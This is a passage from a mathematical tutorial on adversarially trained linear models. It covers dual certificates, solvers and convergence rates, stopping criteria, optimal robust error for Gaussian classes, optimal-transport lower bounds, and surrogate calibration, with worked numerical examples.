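In this boundary case, the logistic risk has no minimiser even though the data are not robustly separable. The points (−1, 0) and (−2, 1) can never both have positive robust margins, but the losses at the other two points keep shrinking as w grows. The infimum can still be found from the dual. Weights of 1/8 on (−1, 0) and (−2, 1) are feasible and give a lower bound of (ln 2)/2, about 0.347. The risk approaches this bound at w = (a, 0) and b = 1.5a as a grows.

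A certificate of non-separability directly bounds the robust error, unlike a bound on the surrogate risk. Every linear classifier must make a robust error on at least one of the points with positive weight pᵢ. If several groups with no points in common each have such a certificate, every classifier makes at least one error in each group. For the four points without a bias, the pair (1, 0) and (−1, 0) has such a certificate, which accounts for the minimum robust error of 1/4 found earlier.

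### The same argument in regression

*Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) uses subgradients to find when adversarial training fits the data exactly. The worst-case squared loss at a point is (|y − w·x| + ε‖w‖∗)². When a model has more features than observations, many weight vectors can make every error y − w·x zero. The relevant interpolator is the one with the smallest dual norm, ‖w‖∗.

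At an exact fit, each absolute error sits at the crease of its V-shaped graph, so its slope can be anything from −1 to 1. These free slopes play the part of the free weights at margin 1 in the hinge loss. Zero is a subgradient of the risk if the slopes can cancel the pull of the norm towards shorter vectors, which grows with ε. Let β be a solution of the dual problem of maximising Σ βᵢyᵢ subject to ‖Σ βᵢxᵢ‖ ≤ 1. The required slopes have size nε|βᵢ|, and they stay within the allowed range exactly when

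ε ≤ 1/(n · max over i of |βᵢ|).

The minimum-norm interpolator minimises the adversarial risk only up to this radius. The theorem assumes the observed input vectors are linearly independent. Lasso and ridge regression, which penalises the squared ℓ2 norm, approach their interpolators only as the penalty tends to zero.

Ribeiro and colleagues also show that w = 0 is optimal exactly when ε ≥ ‖Σ yᵢxᵢ‖ / Σ|yᵢ|. With labels of ±1, the denominator is n, so the squared loss has the same zero-solution threshold as the hinge and logistic losses. Their simplest example has one observation with y = 1 and an input of ℓ2 length 1. The perfect-fit and zero-solution thresholds both equal 1. The solution therefore fits the observation perfectly for every radius below 1 and is zero for every radius above 1.

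The ℓ1 norm is not differentiable where a coefficient is zero, and this affects regression too. In *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression*, Ribeiro, Zachariah and Schön (2022) found that ℓ∞ adversarial training on a diabetes dataset with 442 patients and ten variables set some coefficients to exactly zero, much as the lasso does. They explained the resemblance by writing adversarial training and a variant of the lasso as robust regression against different sets of disturbances. The coordinate conditions give a more direct reason, since a zero coefficient again has to satisfy only an inequality.

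## Computing the solution and deciding when to stop

A certificate is valid whichever solver produced w, so the choice of solver mainly affects speed and accuracy. The best choice depends on the loss, the attack norm and the size of the dataset.

### General-purpose solvers

For the hinge loss, give each point a variable ξᵢ for its loss and let a variable t stand for the dual norm. Training then means solving

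minimise (1/n) Σ ξᵢ subject to ξᵢ ≥ 0, ξᵢ ≥ 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ) + εt and t ≥ ‖w‖∗.

Everything here is linear except possibly the last constraint. Under an ℓ∞ attack, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute weights, and we can express the constraint linearly by adding one variable per weight: uⱼ ≥ wⱼ, uⱼ ≥ −wⱼ and t ≥ Σ uⱼ. Under an ℓ1 attack, which limits the total change across all coordinates, the dual norm is the largest absolute weight, so the constraint becomes t ≥ wⱼ and t ≥ −wⱼ for every j. Both problems are linear programmes. Under an ℓ2 attack, the constraint t ≥ ‖w‖₂ makes the problem a second-order cone programme, which is also a standard type.

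These solvers also return a multiplier for each constraint, and the multipliers on the loss constraints are the certificate weights α. On the four points at ε = 0.5, a linear programming solver can return w = (2/3, 0) with multipliers 1/6, 1/4, 1/4 and 0. These multipliers satisfy the dual constraints and add up to 2/3, the robust hinge risk at w.

General-purpose solvers are accurate but become slow as the number of features grows. Ribeiro and colleagues compared their own method for adversarial linear regression with CVXPY, a Python package that passes convex problems to such solvers. With 30 features, CVXPY took less than a tenth of a second, about the same as their method. With 30,000 features, CVXPY took 165 seconds with its default solver and 100 with a commercial one, while their method took 42. On a wheat dataset with 504 plant lines and 55,067 genetic features, their method finished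 in under five minutes, while CVXPY had not converged after a day.

### Subgradient training

Subgradient training takes gradient steps on attacked inputs and uses on the order of nd operations per pass over n points with d features. The worst perturbation has a closed form, so the multi-step attacks common for neural networks add computation here without benefit.

Each step takes little computation, but the convergence guarantee is weak. After k steps, with suitable step sizes, the risk is within a constant times 1/√k of the minimum. If this gap were exactly 1/√k, it would be 0.01 after 10,000 steps and the next step would reduce it by only 0.0000005, so the loss curve would look flat long before the solution was accurate.

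The creases in the dual norm cause this slow rate. On the four points with the logistic loss and ε = 0.5, the minimiser is close to (0.61, 0). From w = (0.61, 0.01), a subgradient step of size 0.8 moves the second weight down by 0.17, past zero to −0.16, and raises the risk from 0.622 to 0.656. The slope of the ℓ1 norm does not shrink as a weight approaches zero, so a fixed step keeps overshooting.

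### A smooth problem with one extra variable

Ribeiro and colleagues remove the creases from the objective by moving them into a constraint. They let ρt, where ρ is a positive constant, take the place of the entire loss of margin ε‖w‖∗, and solve

minimise (1/n) Σ φ(yᵢ(w·xᵢ) − ρt) subject to ρt ≥ ε‖w‖∗.

For the logistic loss, a smaller t always lowers the objective, so the constraint holds with equality at any solution and the problem is equivalent to the original. The objective is now smooth in (w, t), meaning that its gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved. For the logistic loss, L is at most half the larger of λ and ρ², where λ is the largest eigenvalue of (1/n) Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ. The plain hinge loss is not smooth, so minimising it still requires a linear or cone programme.

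Each iteration takes a gradient step to a point (w̃, t̃) and then, if that point breaks the constraint, moves to the nearest point that satisfies it. This second move is called a projection. For an ℓ2 attack it has a closed form that costs on the order of d operations:

t = ε(ρ‖w̃‖₂ + εt̃)/(ε² + ρ²) and w = (ρt/(ε‖w̃‖₂)) w̃.

(If the first formula gives a negative t, the nearest point is the origin.) For an ℓ∞ attack the projection shrinks every weight by the same amount and stops at zero:

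wⱼ = sign(w̃ⱼ) max(|w̃ⱼ| − ετ, 0) and t = t̃ + ρτ,

where τ is the number that solves

ε Σ max(|w̃ⱼ| − ετ, 0) = ρ(t̃ + ρτ).

As τ grows, the left side never rises and the right side always does, so there is exactly one solution. Sorting the absolute weights shows which of them remain nonzero, after which the equation is linear. The sort takes on the order of d log d operations. (The main text of the paper omits a factor of ρ/ε from this equation, but the derivation in its appendix includes it.)

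On the four points λ is 2.5, so ρ = √2.5 gives L ≤ 1.25 and a safe step size of 1/1.25 = 0.8. Starting from w = 0 and t = 0, the gradient step gives w̃ = (0.4, 0) and t̃ = −0.63. Solving for τ gives 0.44, and the projection then gives w = (0.18, 0), which lowers the robust logistic risk from 0.693 to 0.655. After ten iterations w is (0.585, 0) and the risk is 0.6195, about 0.0002 above the dual lower bound found earlier. From (0.61, 0.01), where the subgradient step overshot, one projected step with the same step size sets the second weight to exactly zero and lowers the risk to 0.619.

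Ribeiro and colleagues recommend setting the constant ρ to the sum of the input lengths divided by √n, which gives 3.24 here. Its square, 10.5, is well above λ, so their step size of 2/λ is too large for their guarantee to hold. Setting ρ = √λ avoids this. A backtracking line search, which halves the step until the objective falls as much as a smooth function should, also works and does not require knowing λ.

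### Rates and running times

Smoothness permits two standard improvements. Accelerated gradient descent adds momentum and computes each gradient slightly further along the direction of the previous step. SAGA computes the gradient at one random data point per step, but it stores the latest gradient for every point and uses the stored values to cancel most of the sampling noise. The table lists the computation per step and the guaranteed error after k steps for an ℓ∞ attack, up to constants.

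| Method | Cost per step | Error after k steps |
|---|---|---|
| Subgradient training, all points | nd | 1/√k |
| Projected gradient descent | nd + d log d | 1/k |
| Accelerated projected gradient descent | nd + d log d | 1/k² |
| Subgradient training, one random point | d | 1/√k |
| Projected stochastic gradient descent | d + d log d | 1/√k |
| SAGA | d + d log d | 1/k |

If all the constants were 1, reaching an error of 0.0001 would take 100 million steps at the rate 1/√k, 10,000 at 1/k and 100 at 1/k². A smooth objective doesn't improve the rate of the stochastic methods that don't store gradients, because sampling noise limits them. SAGA's constant grows with n, but each step takes only about 1/n as much computation as a full pass.

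Ribeiro and colleagues tested the methods on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, under an ℓ∞ attack of radius 0.01. Their methods converged faster than subgradient training, both with full passes and with random sampling. SAGA was much faster than stochastic gradient descent, and its error fell roughly in a straight line on a logarithmic scale, which is faster than its guaranteed rate. They present these results as curves, so the exact size of the advantage is hard to state.

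The same is true of the running times for classification, which come from synthetic data with ten samples per feature. Each pass of SAGA or stochastic gradient descent took rapidly longer as the problem grew. Both methods project once per sample, whereas the full-gradient methods project once per pass, and the projection was written in slow Python code. The comparison therefore reflects the software as well as the algorithms. The paper recommends SAGA when n is large and accelerated gradient descent with a line search otherwise.

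The extra variable does not help in the same way with the squared loss, which is not monotone, so for regression they use the identity

(a + b)² = the minimum over θ between 0 and 1 of a²/θ + b²/(1 − θ)

for positive a and b. A version with more terms turns the worst-case squared loss into a weighted sum of squares. The solver alternates between ridge regression with fixed weights and a closed-form update of the weights. In one test, gradient descent on the original objective was still 10⁻⁶ from the minimum after 10,000 iterations, while this method came within 10⁻¹⁰ in 100.

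### Gradient descent on robustly separable data

The constants in these rates grow with the distance from the starting point to a minimiser, and on robustly separable data the robust logistic risk has no minimiser. Separate work studies how fast gradient descent lowers the loss in this case and which direction w takes.

Charles and colleagues answered the first question for ℓ2 attacks in 2019. They proved that subgradient training with small enough steps reduces the robust logistic risk at a rate of ln²(t)/t after t steps, much faster than the general rate of 1/√t. This is possible because the ℓ2 norm is differentiable everywhere except at w = 0, and the weights stay away from that point after the first few steps. They also analysed an adversarial version of the perceptron, an older algorithm that updates w only on points it gets wrong. If every input has length at most 1 and the largest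 achievable ℓ2 margin is γ, then after at most ((1 + ε)/(γ − ε))² updates, no attack smaller than ε can succeed. For γ = 0.5 and ε = 0.25, that is 25 updates.

Training on attacked inputs can save a great deal of time even though ordinary gradient descent eventually finds the same ℓ2 direction. Take the single point (1, 0) with label +1, start from w = (0, 5) and use a step size of 1. Ordinary logistic training never changes the second weight, and the first grows only like ln t. The point is not at distance 0.9 from the decision boundary until the first weight reaches 10.3, after about 30,000 steps. With an ℓ2 attack of radius 0.9, training takes seven steps, because the attack term also shrinks the second weight. (For this start the theorem in Charles and colleagues gives a lower bound of e⁵⁰ steps for ordinary training, which is far too high, but the number does grow exponentially with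 the unwanted starting weight.)

If each round fits an arbitrary linear separator to all the original and attacked points so far, the number of rounds needed can grow exponentially with the number of features.

Under an ℓ∞ attack, the penalty is not differentiable wherever any weight is zero, which makes the analysis harder. *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (2019) proved that the classifier converges to a maximum-robust-margin direction at a rate of 1/√(ln t), but only for step sizes that are exponentially small in the square root of the number of features.

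*Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, by Yi Feng and Andrea Paudice, removed that restriction in November 2026. For any constant step size, gradient descent on the robust logistic loss converges to the same direction, and the distance from it shrinks at least as fast as a constant times ln ln t/ln t. This ratio is 0.19 after a million steps and still 0.12 after a trillion.

Gradient descent converges to the direction with the largest robust margin among vectors of ℓ2 length 1. The certificate for the maximum robust margin fixes ‖w‖∗ instead, and for an ℓ∞ attack the two problems can have solutions in different directions. With the single point (2, 1), label +1 and ε = 0.5, gradient descent tends to the direction (3, 1), which withstands attacks of any radius below 1.75, while (1, 0) withstands any radius below 2. To get the largest tolerable radius, a practitioner should therefore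 solve the problem with ‖w‖∗ fixed.

### A two-point example

Feng and Paudice use an example to show that their rate cannot be improved in general. The example has two points, (1/2, 1/4) and (1/2, 1/2), both labeled +1, and an ℓ∞ attack of radius 1/4. The best direction is (1, 0). Starting from zero with step size η, the first step on the summed loss gives w = (η/2, 3η/8), and both weights stay positive from then on. The robust margins are therefore w₁/4 at the first point and (w₁ + w₂)/4 at the second.

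The second weight has no effect on the first point's robust margin, because that point's second coordinate equals the radius. It does raise the second point's robust margin, so gradient steps keep increasing it. If s₁ and s₂ are the magnitudes of the loss's slope at the two points, each step adds η(s₁ + s₂)/4 to w₁ and ηs₂/4 to w₂.

For large margins, the slope size is close to e^(−margin). Each step then increases the first weight by an amount roughly proportional to e^(−w₁/4), so w₁ grows like 4 ln t. This makes s₂ roughly proportional to e^(−w₂/4)/t. The sum of 1/t over the steps grows like ln t, so e^(w₂/4) also grows like ln t, and w₂ grows like 4 ln ln t. The ratio w₂/w₁, and with it the error in direction, shrinks like ln ln t/ln t. With η = 1, the second weight is still about a fifth of the first after a million steps.

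Both robust margins are already positive after the first step, so no allowed attack succeeds on either point. The remaining million steps only refine the direction of w. If the direction matters, solving a quadratic programme gives it faster. The programme minimises ‖w‖₂² subject to every robust margin being at least 1, and for these two points the solution is w = (4, 0).

### Datasets with no common rate

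For a fixed robustly separable dataset, the robust logistic loss falls roughly like 1/t under any constant step size. Feng and Paudice prove that no single rate of this kind holds for all such datasets under ℓ∞ attacks. For any radius ε below 2 and any number of steps T above 64/ε, they construct a robustly separable dataset on which the loss after T steps is at least ln(1 + ε/192), whatever the step size.

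The dataset has one point. Its first coordinate is 2 and its other 16T⁴ coordinates are all 1/(4T²), which is smaller than the radius. The best weight on each small coordinate is zero, but gradient descent moves those weights back and forth across zero. If the step size is large, these swings together raise the loss by more than the first coordinate lowers it, while a small step size slows progress on the first coordinate. If training continues, the loss on this dataset tends to zero but rises infinitely often.

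This theorem is a strong worst-case result, but its practical importance is modest. At ε = 1, the smallest dataset it covers has one point and about 286 million features. The guaranteed loss is then only 0.005, whereas a single point already has a positive robust margin when its loss is below ln 2, about 0.693. The theorem also concerns subgradient steps on the original objective. For projected gradient descent on the smooth version, comparing the iterates with a rescaled robust separator gives a bound of order ln²(k)/k after k steps, with constants that depend on the robust margin and the lengths of the inputs but not on the number of features.

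In ordinary training, by contrast, *Improved Convergence of Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2026) proves that on separable data a step size of 1/ε reaches a target loss of ε in a number of steps that grows only as a power of ln(1/ε). *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (2026) lists the known rates at which the margin's gap to the maximum shrinks: 1/ln t for gradient descent, 1/t when the gradient is normalised, and ln t/t² for accelerated methods. According to Feng and Paudice, the existing analysis of faster methods for robust margins does not extend to ℓ∞ attacks. A step size that works well in ordinary training may therefore do badly in adversarial training.

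### When to stop

The loss curve is a poor guide to stopping because it can be flat far from the minimum, keep falling forever on separable data, or rise while the solver is converging. The duality gap has none of these problems and takes about one pass over the data to compute. A solver should stop when the gap falls below a tolerance chosen in advance. With the smooth method, the risk in the gap should use ε‖w‖∗ instead of ρt, because ρt can be larger than ε‖w‖∗ before convergence.

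On robustly separable data the lower bound is zero, so the gap equals the risk, and the robust margins are more informative than the gap. Charles and colleagues give the logistic counterpart of the earlier hinge-sum test, showing that every robust margin is positive once the average robust loss is below (ln 2)/n. Checking the smallest robust margin takes no more computation and often allows an earlier stop. If the goal is the largest margin, the solver should continue until the margin divided by ‖w‖∗ is close to its certified upper bound.

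Most failures have a recognisable sign. The table assumes a classifier without a bias term.

| Sign | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Small weights change sign at each step and the loss zigzags | Subgradient steps overshoot the creases of the ℓ1 norm | Use the projection or shorter steps |
| The loss is flat but the gap is large | The solver is slow | Use an accelerated method or SAGA |
| The weights keep growing and the logistic loss approaches zero | The data are robustly separable | Check the robust margins, then stop or solve the margin problem |
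| The weights shrink to zero and the risk settles at ln 2 (logistic) or 1 (hinge) | The radius is at least the attack norm of the mean signed point | Reduce the radius |
| The risk climbs under projected gradient descent | The step is too long, often because ρ is too large | Set ρ = √λ or use a line search |
| The duality gap is negative | α breaks a dual constraint, or the attack used to compute the risk is too weak | Recompute the risk from the formula and check α |
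| The gap is tiny but robust error is high | The surrogate or the radius suits the data badly, or no linear classifier does well | Change the model or the objective, since more iterations cannot help |

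## The lowest robust error a linear classifier can reach on Gaussian data

For most data, nobody knows the lowest achievable robust error. If a certified minimiser of the surrogate has a high robust error, the cause may therefore be the surrogate, the sample or the data themselves. When both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, an exact formula gives the lowest robust error. A practitioner can generate such data, run the whole procedure on them and measure how far the resulting classifier's robust error exceeds this minimum.

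### The robust error of a given classifier

Suppose that the two classes are equally likely and that inputs with label y have a Gaussian distribution with mean yμ and covariance matrix Σ. The signed point yx then has mean μ in both classes. For a linear classifier w without a bias, the margin is Gaussian with mean w·μ and standard deviation σ(w) = √(wᵀΣw). The attack lowers every margin by ε‖w‖∗, so

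robust error of w = Q((w·μ − ε‖w‖∗)/σ(w)),

where Q(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds t. The best w makes the fraction as large as possible. As before, the length of w has no effect.

### The best classifier and its certificate

Duality turns this maximisation into a convex problem. Let z be any vector with attack norm at most ε. (Here z is a shift of the mean, not the weighted sum of signed points from the earlier certificates.) By the definition of the dual norm, w·z is at most ε‖w‖∗. Combining this with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

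(w·μ − ε‖w‖∗)/σ(w) ≤ w·(μ − z)/σ(w) ≤ √((μ − z)ᵀΣ⁻¹(μ − z)).

The right-hand side is the length of μ − z in the Σ⁻¹ norm, which gives more weight to directions in which the data vary less. Every allowed z bounds what any w can achieve, and the z that minimises this length gives the tightest bound. Finding it means minimising a convex function over a ball. Let D be the minimum length.

The classifier w = Σ⁻¹(μ − z) reaches this limit. It makes the second inequality an equality, and the first is an equality when w·z = ε‖w‖∗. This condition holds exactly when z is the minimiser, because the gradient of half the squared length is −w, and so z minimises the length exactly when no other allowed shift has a larger product with w. To certify that w is optimal, it is therefore enough to find a z that lies in ε times the subdifferential of ‖w‖∗ and satisfies Σw = μ − z. The lowest robust error is Q(D).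 Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019) proved this result in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, and Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020) simplified it to this form in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*.

For μ = (2, 0.5), Σ = I and an ℓ∞ attack with ε = 0.5, the best shift is z = (0.5, 0.5). This leaves μ − z = (1.5, 0), so w = (1.5, 0) and D = 1.5. The certificate holds because z/ε = (1, 1) is a subgradient of the ℓ1 norm at (1.5, 0), where a subgradient's second entry can be anything from −1 to 1.

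| Classifier | Clean error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0.5), best without an attack | 2.0% | 7.3% |
| (1.5, 0), best under attack | 2.3% | 6.7% |

When Σ = I and the attack is ℓ∞, the solution soft-thresholds μ, moving each coordinate towards zero by ε and stopping at zero. Bhagoji and colleagues conclude that the adversary can erase any feature whose mean is smaller than ε. Such a feature can still help the classifier if it is correlated with another. If the two features in the example have correlation −0.5, the best shift is still (0.5, 0.5), but the best classifier becomes (2, 1) and the lowest robust error falls to 4.2%. The second feature no longer separates the classes after the attack, but it cancels some of the noise in the first.

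If ‖μ‖ ≤ ε, the shift z = μ gives w = 0 and a robust error of 1/2. The earlier test for whether w = 0 minimises the surrogate risk of a classifier without a bias is the same inequality, with μ replaced by the mean of the signed training points. With unlimited Gaussian data, w = 0 therefore minimises the surrogate risk only when no classifier can achieve a robust error below 1/2. On the four points, w = 0 minimised the surrogate risk even though better linear classifiers existed.

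### Why a nonlinear classifier does no better

Dan and colleagues give a short proof using an adversary that can subtract z from every positive input and add z to every negative one. This attack turns the problem into ordinary classification of two Gaussian classes with means ±(μ − z), where the lowest possible error is Q(D). Since the adversary could also choose other attacks, the robust error of any classifier is at least Q(D). The linear classifier Σ⁻¹(μ − z) attains this bound. In the example, the attack moves the class means to ±(1.5, 0), so even a deep network would be wrong at least 6.7% of the time.

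The lowest clean error is a poor guide to the lowest robust error. One of their examples compares two problems with Σ = I and an ℓ∞ radius of 6/√d. The mean is (6, 0, …, 0) in the first problem, while in the second it has the same length but every coordinate equals 6/√d. The lowest clean error is about one in a billion in both. When d = 10,000, the lowest robust error is still below two in a billion in the first problem, but it is 1/2 in the second because the adversary can cancel the mean in every coordinate.

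### Clean accuracy and unequal classes

Whether robustness reduces clean accuracy depends on how the attack norm relates to the covariance. For an ℓ2 attack with Σ = I, the best shift z points along μ, so μ − z has the same direction as μ, and the same classifier minimizes robust error at every radius ε below ‖μ‖₂. For an ℓ∞ attack, the direction of μ − z usually changes with ε, and when it does, robustness reduces clean accuracy.

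Unequal classes create a trade-off even for ℓ2 attacks. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2022), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, let a share π of the data be positive and write the log class ratio as h = ln((1 − π)/π). With Σ = I and ε < ‖μ‖₂, they prove that the best robust classifier predicts +1 when

(1 − ε/‖μ‖₂) μ·x > h/2.

Without an attack, the first factor is 1. The attack shrinks it, which enlarges the region where the classifier predicts the more common class. The paper's plotted example has ‖μ‖₂ = 1, π = 0.2 and ε = 0.5. For these values, the formulas give the clean-best rule a clean error of 11.2% and a robust error of 20.8%. The robust rule has a clean error of 13.7% and a robust error of 18.6%. Under attack, the clean-best rule is worse than always predicting −1, which is wrong 20% of the time.

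For ℓ∞ attacks, Dobriban and colleagues prove that the best linear classifier soft-thresholds μ and compares the score with h/2. The shifting argument does not require equal classes, so it extends this result to all classifiers and any covariance, with weights Σ⁻¹(μ − z).

They also study three Gaussian classes with means on a line, where the best robust rule can change abruptly. If the region assigned to the middle class is a slab narrower than 2ε, every point in it lies within ε of another region, so no point in it can be classified robustly. The best rule either makes the slab wider than 2ε or never predicts the middle class, and a slight change in the class proportions can switch it from one to the other. They prove this for rules that divide space into parallel slabs, and conjecture that no other rule does better.

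### When a surrogate finds the best robust classifier

Dobriban and colleagues also ask when minimising a surrogate recovers the best robust classifier, assuming Σ = I and unlimited data. Without a bias term, any nonzero minimiser of a strictly decreasing loss, convex or not, points in the best robust direction. This is because the robust margin has a fixed spread when the length of w is fixed, so raising its mean always lowers the average loss. The same holds for the hinge loss, even though it is flat above margin 1, because some Gaussian margins always fall below 1.

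For classifiers with a bias, their theorem states that the surrogate still recovers these weights, with zero bias, if the loss is convex or the classes are balanced. The proof needs both conditions, because it uses Jensen's inequality, which requires a convex loss, and replaces the label with zero, which is the label's average only when the classes are equally likely. Ordinary logistic regression is a counterexample for unequal classes, because its best bias is −h.

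With unequal classes, whether the surrogate succeeds depends on the loss, and the logistic loss does. The shifting argument shows that the robust logistic risk is never below the ordinary logistic risk on the shifted classes. The two are equal at w = 2Σ⁻¹(μ − z) and b = −h, which minimise the ordinary risk and therefore also the robust risk. These parameters give the best robust classifier at a particular scale. In the worked example, where h = 0, robust logistic regression would return (3, 0).

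Minimizing the robust hinge risk can give a classifier whose robust error is not the lowest possible. In the example with 20% positive points, the robust hinge risk is lowest at w = 0 and b = −1, where it equals 0.4. This classifier always predicts −1, so its robust error is 20%, although a linear classifier can reach 18.6%. A valid certificate that the hinge risk is minimized would not reveal this gap.

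### Learning the classifier from a sample

In practice μ and Σ are unknown. Dan and colleagues estimate both from n labelled points, solve the convex problem with the estimates in place of the true values, and use the resulting w. If D is not close to zero, the robust error of this classifier exceeds Q(D) by at most a constant times

D · e^(−D²/2) · d/n

with high probability for large n. They also prove that in the worst case no method can improve on this by more than lower-order factors in D. The excess therefore shrinks like 1/n, faster than the 1/√n typical of learning theory, and twice as many features require about twice as many points.

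Ordinary classification has the same rate, with the Σ⁻¹ length of μ in place of D. In the worked example, the attack reduces the squared length from 4.25 to 2.25, which multiplies the leading exponential factor by e (about 2.7). For ℓ2 attacks with Σ = I, the multiplier is exp(ε‖μ‖₂ − ε²/2), which stays bounded when ε is at most of order 1/‖μ‖₂ but can grow exponentially with d when both μ and ε are large.

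An earlier method by Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues used the average signed point itself as w. With more data, this converges to the classifier that is best without an attack. In the worked example, its robust error would stay about 0.6 percentage points above the minimum, however large the sample. Dan and colleagues saw the error level off in the same way in simulations with 50 features.

Bhagoji and colleagues study an average-case version with Σ = I in which μ is drawn from a Gaussian distribution. They find the exact lowest expected robust error for every n, which closes the log d factor gap between Schmidt and colleagues' upper and lower bounds on the number of samples required.

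### ℓ2 attacks and linear transformers

For an ℓ2 attack, the best shift is z = εw/‖w‖₂. Substituting it into Σw = μ − z gives

w = (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ, where τ‖w‖₂ = ε.

The attack has the same effect as adding variance τ to every feature. For Σ = diag(4, 1), μ = (3, 1.6) and ε = 1, the solution is τ = 1 and w = (0.6, 0.8), compared with w = (0.75, 1.6) without an attack. The robust classifier relies relatively less on the second, less noisy feature. Its robust error is 7.5%, compared with 8.3% for the classifier that minimizes clean error.

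Kumano (2026) derives this form in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* and credits closely related results to Bhagoji, Dan and their colleagues. The paper studies a linear transformer, a simplified version of the network used in language models. The transformer's input contains N labelled examples of a new task and one attacked point to classify, and its parameters stay fixed. The tasks are rotated copies of one Gaussian problem.

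Kumano proves that adversarial training on T such tasks brings the robust error on a new task to within a constant times (1/√T + 1/N) of the optimum. The proof assumes the network has at least as many layers as Σ has distinct eigenvalues in whose eigenspaces μ has a component. If there are two or more such eigenvalues, ordinary training leaves a fixed gap from the optimum even with unlimited tasks and examples. If there is only one, adding τ just rescales the weights, and ordinary training is enough. In a simulation with 100 features and ten such eigenvalues, a ten-layer network trained adversarially essentially reached the optimum. A two-layer network came close, so the depth condition is sufficient but not necessary. Under further conditions, reaching the same fixed excess error takes one example for clean prediction but on the order of √d for robust prediction.

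### Lower bounds for any distribution

The shifting argument is a special case of a bound that needs no Gaussian assumption. If a point from one class lies within 2ε of a point from the other in the attack norm, the adversary can move both to the same place, where any classifier is wrong about at least one of them. Pairing up as much of the two classes as possible in this way therefore gives a lower bound on robust error.

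Optimal transport, the theory behind the Wasserstein distance, finds the best pairing. Let a pair cost 0 if its points lie within 2ε and 1 otherwise, and let C be the lowest average cost of pairing the two classes. Bhagoji and colleagues prove that, for equally likely classes, the lowest robust error of any classifier is exactly

(1 − C)/2.

*Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* gives a simpler proof and shows that no classifier can beat chance exactly when the type-∞ Wasserstein distance between the classes is at most 2ε. For the Gaussian classes this distance is 2‖μ‖, so the condition is again ‖μ‖ ≤ ε. The paper also derives a weaker bound from the type-p distance for finite p. That bound is positive on these Gaussian classes only when ‖μ‖ < ε, where the lowest error is already known to be 1/2.

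For a finite set of equally weighted points, the minimum number of robust errors equals the largest number of conflicting pairs that can be chosen without reusing a point. On the four points at ε = 0.5, only (−1, 0) and (−2, 1) conflict, so the lowest robust error of any classifier is 1/4, and w = (2/3, 0) attains it. At ε = 0.4 no points conflict and the bound is zero, but a linear classifier needs a bias to attain it. In general, a restricted class of classifiers may be unable to reach the bound.

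To prove that a linear classifier attains the bound, one must find a pairing whose value equals the classifier's robust error. In the Gaussian case, one can shift the two classes by z and pair the parts that then overlap. This depends on the shared covariance, because if the covariances differ, even the best classifier for unperturbed data generally has a curved boundary.

Bhagoji and colleagues computed the bound for ℓ2 attacks on three image datasets, using 2,000 training images from each of two classes. Adversarially trained networks had errors above the bound, and the gap grew with the attack radius. Training stopped converging beyond a radius of 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10. The bound applies to the sampled images, and a finite sample gives a lower value on average than the full distribution, so the true limit may be higher.

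*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* extends these bounds from the 0-1 loss to convex losses, including cross-entropy, and to any number of classes. For a finite sample, the bound is the solution of a finite-dimensional convex problem with constraints for combinations of points from different classes. Dropping the constraints that involve many classes makes the problem easier to solve and still gives a valid, though possibly looser, lower bound.

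The four points show why a separate bound for cross-entropy is useful. At ε = 0.5 the adversary can move the two conflicting points to the same place. If the classifier assigns probability p to the positive class there, the two losses are at least −ln p and −ln(1 − p), which sum to at least 2 ln 2. The average over the four points is therefore at least (ln 2)/2, about 0.347. Since −ln p is never below 1 − p, the 0-1 theory also gives a cross-entropy bound, but of only 0.25. The value (ln 2)/2 equals the earlier lower limit on the robust logistic risk of linear classifiers with a bias, so on this dataset no more flexible model can have a lower robust cross-entropy than linear classifiers can approach.

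## When the surrogate's minimiser does not minimise robust error

On the four points with an ℓ∞ attack of radius 1.2, the classifier that minimises the robust hinge risk has a robust error of 1, the highest possible. Among classifiers without a bias, w = 0 is the only minimiser because the radius exceeds the ℓ∞ norm of the mean signed point, which is 1. Dual weights of 1/4 on every point certify that w = 0 is optimal, since they give a lower bound of 1, equal to its risk.

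The classifier w = (1, 0) has a higher hinge risk, 1.2, but a robust error of only 1/2, because (2, 1) and (−2, 1) have robust margins of 0.8. No linear classifier through the origin has a lower robust error. The clean margin at (1, 0) or (−1, 0) is at most |w₁|, and the attack lowers it by 1.2(|w₁| + |w₂|), so both points are robust errors for every w.

The failure occurs even if a score of zero does not count as an error. The classifier (0, 0.01) has a hinge risk of 1.012, still below 1.2, yet the adversary can make it misclassify all four points. Its risk is low only because its weight vector is short. If we fix ‖w‖∗ = 1, the robust hinge risk on this dataset becomes 2.2 − w₁, which w = (1, 0) minimises. Most of the theory for linear classifiers fixes the length of w in this way, but this does not solve the problem in general.

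### Calibration and consistency

A surrogate is consistent for robust error over a class of classifiers if, for every data distribution, any sequence of classifiers in the class whose surrogate risk converges to its infimum over the class also has robust error that converges to its infimum over the class. Practitioners want this property, but it is hard to check because it involves whole distributions.

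Calibration is a condition on one input at a time. Let η be the probability that an input x has label +1, and let a be the classifier's score at x. The conditional surrogate risk at x is

ηφ(a) + (1 − η)φ(−a),

and the conditional robust error is the same average with the robust 0-1 loss in place of φ. A surrogate is calibrated if for every x, every η and every tolerance t > 0 there is a δ > 0 with this property: any classifier in the class whose conditional surrogate risk at x is less than δ above the lowest in the class has a conditional robust error less than t above the lowest in the class. If a single δ works for every x and η, the surrogate is uniformly calibrated.

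Bao and colleagues originally took the lowest conditional risk over all inputs as well as all classifiers, and stated that calibration always implies consistency. In a 2021 corrigendum, they corrected the definition and withdrew the statement. The main theorems still hold with small changes.

### Convex losses at even odds

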